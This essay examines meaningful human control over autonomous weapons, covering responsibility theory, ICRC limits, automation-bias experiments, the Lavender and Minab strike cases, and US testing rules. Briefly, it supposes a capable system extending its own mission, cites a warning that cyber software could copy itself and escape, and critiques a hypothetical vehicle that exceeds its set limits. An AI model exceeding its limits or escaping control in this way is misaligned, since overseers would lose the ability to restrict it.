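*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. A man with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone, yet be unable to act on it. We don't blame him in the usual way, because his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. The paper applies the same idea to machines and proposes two conditions for meaningful human control.

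The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare children, the system has to detect when children are present and change what it does. Getting the right answer by luck is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

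The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but the condition is not met because no one has both kinds of understanding.

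A weapon can meet either condition without the other. An officer may understand a simple radar-seeking munition perfectly, but if it keeps attacking radars after a ceasefire, it no longer tracks the officer's reasons. A general-purpose AI model might track a commander's reasons closely while nobody understands it well enough to predict when it will stop doing so.

Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it, because the weapon's behaviour fits the commander's actual reasons. This seems right, though it sounds odd. A commander whose massacre goes to plan has not lost control, and a court should have little trouble identifying who is responsible.

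The account is harder to use as a test, because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. They also suggest making the problem easier by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may be safe enough in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

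### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this second route. In its position of May 2021, ICRC (2021) recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes four kinds of limit:

| Limit on | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars | A van may carry soldiers at launch and a family an hour later |
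| Area, duration and number of strikes | A small zone for a short time | Less can change after the commander's decision |
| Situation | Only where there are no civilians | A mistake is less likely to kill one |
| Supervision | An operator who can step in and switch the weapon off | Somebody can respond if things do change |

The ICRC based these limits largely on the restricted ways in which armed forces already used autonomous weapons. In 2021, it knew of none in use against people except landmines. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) described much the same practice in October of that year, but the description was becoming less accurate because Russia was launching V2U drones that nobody could supervise, as they had no communication link. ICRC (2026) asked for the same kinds of limit again in March, but it can no longer rely as much on the argument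 that armies already observe them.

### Two square kilometres or four hundred

Limits on area and time are the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a drone hunts military vehicles in a district where 0.5 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour. If it sees all of them, the number it can expect to meet is:

vehicles met = rate of entry × area × time

Suppose also that the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones.

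| | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2 square kilometres | 400 square kilometres |
| Time | 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Civilian vehicles that enter | 0.25 | 1,800 |
| Chance that none enters | 78% | Practically zero |
| Expected misidentifications | 0.0025 | 18 |

Before the short search, the commander can send another drone to check the vehicles already in the two square kilometres. She can't check any that arrive later, but if vehicles arrive independently, there is a 78% chance that none will. Although the weapon still picks its own target and nobody approves the shot, the result will probably be close to what she intended when she launched it.

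Her knowledge at launch is of very little use in the long search. Better software could make up for this in principle, but reducing the expected misidentifications to 0.0025 would require it to be 7,200 times as reliable, with only one mistake in 720,000 vehicles.

The number of strikes a system can carry out also matters. A drone with one warhead can make at most one of the 18 mistakes, but on average it would do so after half an hour unless it found a real target sooner. A group of 20 such drones could make all 18.

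A fixed limit in square kilometres would work badly in some places. At sea, where perhaps 0.0001 civilian vessels enter each square kilometre every hour, the long search would meet only 0.36 on average, not many more than the short search meets on land. Article 36 also argued that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. Limiting the number of civilians a weapon is likely to meet would make more sense, but someone would then have to estimate the traffic honestly.

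Short searches also don't reduce the total risk to civilians if an army runs enough of them. If it launched 7,200 short searches at random places in the district, they would meet 1,800 civilian vehicles, as many as the one long search. The limits help because they give a commander little reason to launch unless she already has evidence of a target. If she has seen an enemy lorry in those two square kilometres, she can expect about one misidentification for every 400 searches.

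The limits also make such weapons less useful. A drone that searches only where someone has already seen a target will find few new ones, and finding unknown targets is a large part of the weapons' appeal. Article 36 and the ICRC would presumably accept that tradeoff, but an army short of reconnaissance drones might not.

Unlike supervision, limits on area and time do not need a radio link, so they are suited to wars where jamming is common. The time limit is more reliable because jammers can also disrupt satellite positioning. A drone that has lost its position may leave its zone without detecting the error, but its battery will still run out.

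### Is the phrase too vague to bind anyone?

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about military technology, thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" has held back the negotiations. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Holland Michel observes that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by writing the targeting code years earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini want to keep the standard, but in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* they agree that even its supporters are far from settling its content.

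European governments understand human control differently. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), Germany wants people to keep control at all times, with the degree of control depending on the weapon and the situation. France would accept "partially autonomous" weapons if it has taken suitable measures throughout their life cycle, including during software development. Britain prefers the term "context-appropriate human involvement". All three say they support human control, but they could disagree about whether a particular drone is acceptable.

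Article 36 says it always intended "meaningful human control" to start a discussion, and that "appropriate" or "effective" would need defining just as much. This was a good defence in 2016, but it is less convincing after ten more years of talks. The Geneva expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is longer but no more precise.

A vague requirement can still be binding, however. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, and few people consider the rule meaningless. The European Defence Fund already makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants, so its officials have to decide whether a project meets it. The better response to vagueness is to add measurable limits to the requirement. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, for example, proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and "discernment".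 States would argue about the numbers for time and geography, but an investigator could check whether a drone had searched for fifteen minutes or nine hours. Discernment would be much harder to check.

### Was control ever in one person's hands?

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has studied how armed forces choose targets, and argues that control is spread over a long process rather than held by one person at a trigger. Horowitz and Scharre describe air strikes in a similar way. For a planned strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may choose and authorise the target. The pilot then carries out the mission, relying entirely on sensors to locate the target. If meaningful human control required the pilot to choose the target, an ordinary air strike would not meet the standard.

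Defenders have given two conflicting replies. One, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, largely agrees with Ekelhof. It treats human control as the whole set of structures that people build to manage war, so a weapon is impermissible if it does not fit the rules of those structures. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control at the time of use.

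The second reply seems to address the question better. In the planned air strike, many people share the work, but together they chose that particular building. When a drone searches 400 square kilometres for a target, the lawyers, the staff and the commander may all have done their jobs without any of them choosing the vehicle it hits. Ekelhof's finding is a good reason not to look for control in one person, but it doesn't show that control survives when nobody in the process chooses the target.

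Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They accept that a commander can control a weapon without being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that following today's targeting procedures is enough. A commander would have to judge such things as the software's resistance to hacking and whether her staff could switch the drone off in time, and a procedure that requires these judgments doesn't necessarily enable her to make them.

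### Certify, command or pay attention

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has proposed "meaningful human certification" instead of control. People make mistakes under pressure, so she would put more weight on proving beforehand that a weapon works. This is appealing for a ship's gun, whose crew has little time to make judgments. But a certificate that the software is right 99% of the time would apply equally to the short search and the long one, even though the long one would be expected to produce 7,200 times as many mistakes. A useful certificate would have to state where and for how long the army may use the weapon, which are limits that supporters of meaningful human control already want. Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control also includes testing.

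*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong model because it makes a person supervise too closely. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. The paper proposes that commanders treat autonomous machines similarly. It argues that this would be faster and would keep working when an enemy cuts the link to the operator.

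They illustrate it with an imaginary robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify him if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he finds out, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

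This behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but it is a worrying model for a weapon. Suppose the commander had told an armed drone to notify him before attacking anything within 200 metres of a house, and the drone lost its link and attacked anyway because that seemed to serve his purpose. Exceeding its limits may kill a family, whereas waiting usually means losing an opportunity. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. An army can give a lieutenant freedom partly because it can punish him if he ignores his limits.

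Their objection about jamming is fair against versions of the standard that require constant supervision, but it is much weaker against limits on area and time, because the commander sets those before launch.

Holland Michel instead proposes "mindful" control, a standard that is more demanding for the user, who must be present, undistracted and aware of their own biases. He thinks the current standard makes it too easy for an army to install an off switch that nobody ever touches. An interface could, for instance, make users check other sources for signs of civilians before approving an attack. After a wrongful strike, investigators could ask whether the user had paid attention or had simply trusted the machine.

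He is right that equipment does not make anyone think, and automation bias makes people less likely to. But a state of mind is harder to inspect than a search area. Attention also cannot replace information, since even the most mindful officer would not know which of 1,800 vehicles will cross the drone's path. Mindful control therefore works best as an addition to the limits, and mainly for weapons that leave someone time to think.

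### Where Russell's theory fits

Unlike Russell's theory, which constrains how a machine reasons, meaningful human control mostly constrains how people use the machine. Russell and the campaigners both worry that a machine will keep pursuing an objective after people have stopped wanting it to.

Meaningful human control most resembles an assistance game in its tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons. An assistance game is one way to build such a system, but tracking does not require a machine to learn or to be uncertain. A simple gun that fires only at fast objects over an empty sea may respond well enough to its crew's reasons, because most of the cases in which it would go wrong do not arise there.

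Tracing has no real counterpart in the assistance game. A machine could learn its commander's preferences so well that it nearly always did what she wanted, even though nobody understood how. Under Russell's model, this would be a success, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say she did not control the machine.

The two approaches compensate for each other's weaknesses. A limit on area and time works even if the software is crude or misrepresents what people want, so it is the better protection against the mistakes of today's drones. But it depends on the machine staying within the limit. A far more capable system might find a way to extend its own mission, and it would then matter a great deal whether its own goals gave it a reason to stop.

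## Does a person who approves each strike control the outcome?

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. Patriot crews rely on automated tracking and identification to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents to an error in an automated decision aid and to human failures that let the error through. The units routinely defaulted to the automated settings, so the people who might have caught the error were used to following the system.

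A person who approves each strike controls the outcome only if they would have refused a bad one. Whether they would depends heavily on what they can check, how long they have and how many other strikes await their approval. Experiments suggest that people resist bad advice fairly often when they can see the evidence for themselves, but in war they often can't see it.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

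Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

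People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time will disagree with a person about half the time, however accurate that person is. So if people changed their answers only when the advice disagreed with them, they did so in about 46% of disagreements, and some of them were right to change.

Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more deferential to it. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways too.

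In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

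Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have made this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets failed to catch 8.3% of the AI's wrong recommendations and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people are more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the percentages seem to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included an AI adviser, so about 524 of their rounds would have had AI advice. The percentages are out of 516, which is nearly all of those rounds. Cadets got 77% of their practice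 rounds right, so rounds in which they were already correct probably account for many of the "rejections".

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The advice was no more accurate with that label than without it, so the cadets were trusting the label. Kahn and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army that labelled its software honestly.

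The cadets were volunteers earning a tiny amount of course credit, not officers choosing whom to kill. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because cadets could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Those errors may matter more as software improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

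### Twenty seconds a name

Israel's army has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Lavender to recommend people as targets and Gospel to recommend buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, although about 10% were wrong. If these figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people.

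The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, presents both this account and the Israeli army's. The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and it dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact".

Calling Lavender a database does little to show that officers reviewed its names carefully, because they can approve names from a database as hastily as from any other list. The dispute over how much time they had is more important. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think what mattered was how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. The Cove argues that an army using such tools on this scale needs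 a clear procedure for human review whether officers have 20 seconds or 200. This is true, but the actual time still matters greatly to the people on the list.

### The arithmetic of a long list

Even good software can produce a list with many civilians on it. Suppose an army scans the records of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 of whom are fighters. Its software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

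| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 |

The list has 27,800 names, and 35% of them are civilians. The software wrongly flags only 1% of civilians, but there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so it puts thousands of civilians on the list. An officer who hears the 1% figure might mistakenly expect about 1% of the list to be civilians.

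Reviewing the whole list takes 154 hours at 20 seconds a name and 4,633 hours at ten minutes a name. Ten officers working eight hours a day would finish in two days at the faster speed and 58 days at the slower one.

The longer review is worth having only if it catches more mistakes. Suppose an officer with 20 seconds rejects 10% of the civilians and 1% of the fighters flagged by the software, while an officer with ten minutes rejects 80% of the civilians and 10% of the fighters. An army could instead skip the review and make the software stricter, so that it flags 70% of fighters and 0.1% of civilians.

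| | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20 seconds each | 17,820 | 8,820 | 33% |
| Ten minutes each | 16,200 | 1,960 | 11% |
| Stricter software, no review | 14,000 | 980 | 7% |

With these numbers, the quick review achieves almost nothing, even though a human has approved every name. The stricter setting protects more civilians than the long review does, but it also misses more fighters. Using both would leave 196 civilians on the list and take about 2,500 hours. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the commanders who chose the threshold had much more influence over who died than the officers who reviewed the names.

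### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the primary school in Minab that Vals AI later used in its tests of AI models. At least 123 of the more than 150 dead were children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times reports in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

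The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls separated it from the military area, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

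American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software, in the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarising Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

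This sounds like an error of omission, in which people assume nothing is wrong because a machine has not warned them. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be accurate if staff expected the software to run a check that it did not run.

CNN's reporting puts more of the blame on commanders. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. Ignoring a machine's warning is nearly the opposite of automation bias, but both accounts can be true if staff trusted Maven too much while their superiors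 ignored alerts in the targeting database.

Much of the public argument has been about whether to blame people or AI. In March, former military officials told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the fault lay with people who had fed old data into Maven. The later reports of overreliance don't overturn this, since relying too much on software is a human mistake too. The evidence for each claim varies:

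| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Strong: Tomahawk fragments and an early Pentagon review |
| The database wrongly listed the site as military | Fairly strong: officials told several news outlets |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Fair: unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Fair: unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
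| Maven first proposed the school as a target | Unknown |
| An AI system decided to attack the school | None |

The role of Claude, Anthropic's model, is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that it worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No public evidence links Claude to the choice of the school. Ihor Matviyuk, a director of the drone-maker Aero Center, told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, but he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

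The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Officials said it had been almost complete for months, but in October they planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting contradicts him, but the commanders thought they were approving an attack on a military base. They had the power to refuse, which is one part of meaningful human control, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to use it.

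The Pentagon had also recently removed people whose job was to supply that kind of knowledge. In 2022 it started a programme to map where civilians were before an attack, but it ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that no one from the remaining civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

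### When the software is right

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Decision-support software can also save a great deal of work. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In principle, an army could assign some of the other 1,980 people to check targets. But the comparison doesn't measure how many targets were wrong, and in Iran the time saved seems to have gone into hitting more targets faster.

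Software could have helped save the school. Someone who compared recent satellite images with older ones would have seen the new walls and the separate entrance, and computers are good at comparing images. After the strike, Palantir updated Maven to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven had already found some anomalies.

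More accurate software can also reduce the total number of mistakes while making people worse at catching them. Suppose software is wrong about 10% of targets and a wary officer catches 80% of the errors, so mistakes that get through make up 2% of all targets. If better software is wrong about only 1%, and the officer has grown complacent and catches only 10% of the errors, 0.9% get through. The officer contributes much less, but fewer people die by mistake, unless the army responds by attacking more than about twice as many targets.

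### Which checks help?

The best-supported remedy is to have people check a recommendation against other information. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Showing users an explanation is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

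A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers use the same data. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors and they work independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If they both consult a database that lists a school as a naval base, neither has any reason to object, and a third reviewer wouldn't either. At Minab, recent images or the 2019 note would probably have helped more than another reviewer's approval.

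The evidence for training is weaker. The cadets did better than the civilians, but they had chosen a military career and took the test three years later, after AI had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's results give some reason to worry about very short courses, because people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it more than people with almost none.

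More review time should help, though it is hard to say how much. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established that time pressure increases reliance on automation. In their experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had shorter time limits and better-hidden aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors officers catch in real targeting files when they have 20 seconds and when they have ten minutes. Even with ten minutes, officers would presumably catch few errors if they only reread the same wrong entry.

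An army could also measure how often its reviewers disagree with the software. In the invented example, 35% of the flagged people are civilians, so careful reviewers should reject roughly a third of the list. If they reject only 2%, then even if every rejection is correct, 34% of the approved names still belong to civilians. A low rejection rate is a clear warning if the army has audited a large enough sample, carefully enough, to know how often the software is wrong. A high rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers who reject names at random will also disagree with the software. An army could check for this by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many the reviewers catch. This makes sense statistically, but there is little direct evidence of how well it would work in a targeting cell.

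The Cove suggests several procedures for Australian units, none of which has been tested. One is for a legal officer to ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which fits the research well. Another is for the operator to read out the software's confidence score and for the commander to acknowledge it before authorising the strike. This might backfire, because the cadets deferred more to an adviser with a reassuring label even though its advice was no better, and a commander who has just repeated "point nine four" aloud may find it harder to refuse the strike.

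Armies could also require the person and the machine to agree before an attack, so that either could stop it. If the accounts by Kahn and colleagues and CNN are right, this rule would have protected the Iranian airliner, which Aegis had identified as civilian, and probably the school, if a warning that the target data was out of date had blocked the strike until someone checked the site. It would not have saved the aircraft that the Patriots shot down, because the crews trusted the machine when it was wrong, so the two would still have agreed.

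## How do armed forces test and approve weapons that act on their own?

An operator cannot approve an attack by a drone that has lost its radio link, so people have to control it through decisions made before launch. Engineers can restrict what the drone attacks, where and for how long. Testers can measure how often it picks the wrong target, lawyers can check whether an army could use it lawfully, and senior officials can refuse to field it.

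The United States requires all of these steps in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. But the directive bans no type of weapon and sets no minimum standard of reliability. It takes tens of thousands of trials to show that a weapon very rarely attacks the wrong target, and a clever enemy or a software update can make the results outdated.

### Limits set before launch

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from its operator. For a munition that searches for radars, engineers might load a list of enemy radar signals, draw a boundary on its map and set a timer that ends the search.

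The directive sets no maximum area or duration. An officer who intends a drone to search 400 square kilometres for nine hours can meet this requirement, as long as the drone stays inside that area and stops on time.

The US rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators has become less explicit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that they would not start choosing new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version drops that sentence. This probably matters less than it seems to, because a drone that chooses its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, and both versions generally require senior officials to approve such weapons.

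Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. These reviews can establish that a weapon has lawful uses, but not that a particular attack will be lawful, since that depends on who is near the target. If the weapon's software learned from examples, the lawyers rely heavily on the testers, because nobody can work out from the design alone what the weapon will attack.

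### Who has to approve a weapon

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

At the first of two reviews, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and comes with a plan for realistic tests. At the second, they check the test results, the training of operators and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. A weapon must repeat both reviews if its software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

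The directive would sort some familiar weapons like this if someone proposed them today:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks the target and locks on | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots at missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | Defends people against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | Defends a vessel against objects |
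| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Uses no lethal or physical force |
| Munition that hunts radars, like the Harpy | Yes | Picks its own targets in an attack |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Yes | Picks its own targets in an attack |
| Piloted drone with new software that picks targets | Yes | Becomes an autonomous weapon |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | Directive does not apply | Excludes cyber systems |

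The weapons marked "No" still need testing and a legal review. These exemptions are mostly sensible, because missiles and drones carry no passengers and leave little time for a decision. Leaving out cyber systems is harder to defend, because Dubber and Lazar warn that such software could copy itself and escape. The directive also leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven, which are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

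Some weapons are hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. A weapon that attacks a specific group chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one. If so, the swarm could end up searching for any tank in the area without having gone through senior review.

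The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the Pentagon intends to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, it can apparently skip the senior review, although commanders would need approval to switch to autonomous attacks later. The Geneva expert group's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so the same drone could count as autonomous under it.

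The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive did not let a waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops this limit but still requires legal reviews elsewhere in the text. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The weapon may already be in use before the waiver is reported.

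### Why the directive requires neither a ban nor a person in the loop

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. An officer who decides to send a drone into a particular valley on a particular night may have exercised enough judgment, even if the drone selects which lorry to hit.

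A 2018 US government paper defends the word "appropriate" on the grounds that the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. This is a good reason not to require approval for every shot from a ship's gun. It is a weaker reason not to set a stricter rule for drones that hunt people, since the Pentagon could have written separate rules for the two weapons.

Officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do, and a ban would remove that option. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

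The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking, but it does not define an acceptable level.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose the Pentagon decided that a weapon may wrongly attack in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with civilians. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

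(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the weapon fails once.

A weapon must also be far better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the standard, failing on average once in 10,000 encounters, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it must fail only about once in 585,000 encounters.

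Testers can save money by flying drones without warheads and recording what the drones would have attacked. One flight over a busy road could then include many encounters. But the trials have to be independent. If testers fly past 300 different scenes 100 times each, and the software always reacts to the same scene in the same way, they have only 300 independent trials. A record with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 1%. Simulations can add variety, but only of kinds that their programmers thought to include.

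The results also apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose a weapon has shown a failure rate of one in 10,000 in desert tests, and an army then uses it in a farming region. If 1% of the people there ride quad bikes, which never appeared in the tests, and the software mistakes 10% of the riders for soldiers, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 900.

Enemies make this worse because they look for the rare cases in which a weapon fails. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary encounters can occur every time if an enemy discovers its cause and can reproduce it. The directive lists decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations as possible causes of failure, and requires tests against enemies who adapt. But testers cannot include the decoys that an enemy will invent after studying a captured drone.

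Software updates bring two of the directive's requirements into conflict. Testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, but they must also test it again after changes. If testers can run 1,000 independent trials a day, 30,000 trials take a month. An army that updates its drones every two weeks to keep up with new decoys would never finish testing one version before it fielded the next. The directive allows more limited tests after an update, to check that critical safety features still work. Limited tests are reasonable if engineers have only changed a timer, but riskier if they have retrained the network that recognises targets, because retraining can change how it classifies objects unrelated to the new decoys.

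Testing is much better for rejecting weapons that fail often than for certifying ones that rarely fail. Limits on place and time make test results more useful because they can keep a weapon in surroundings like those it was tested in.

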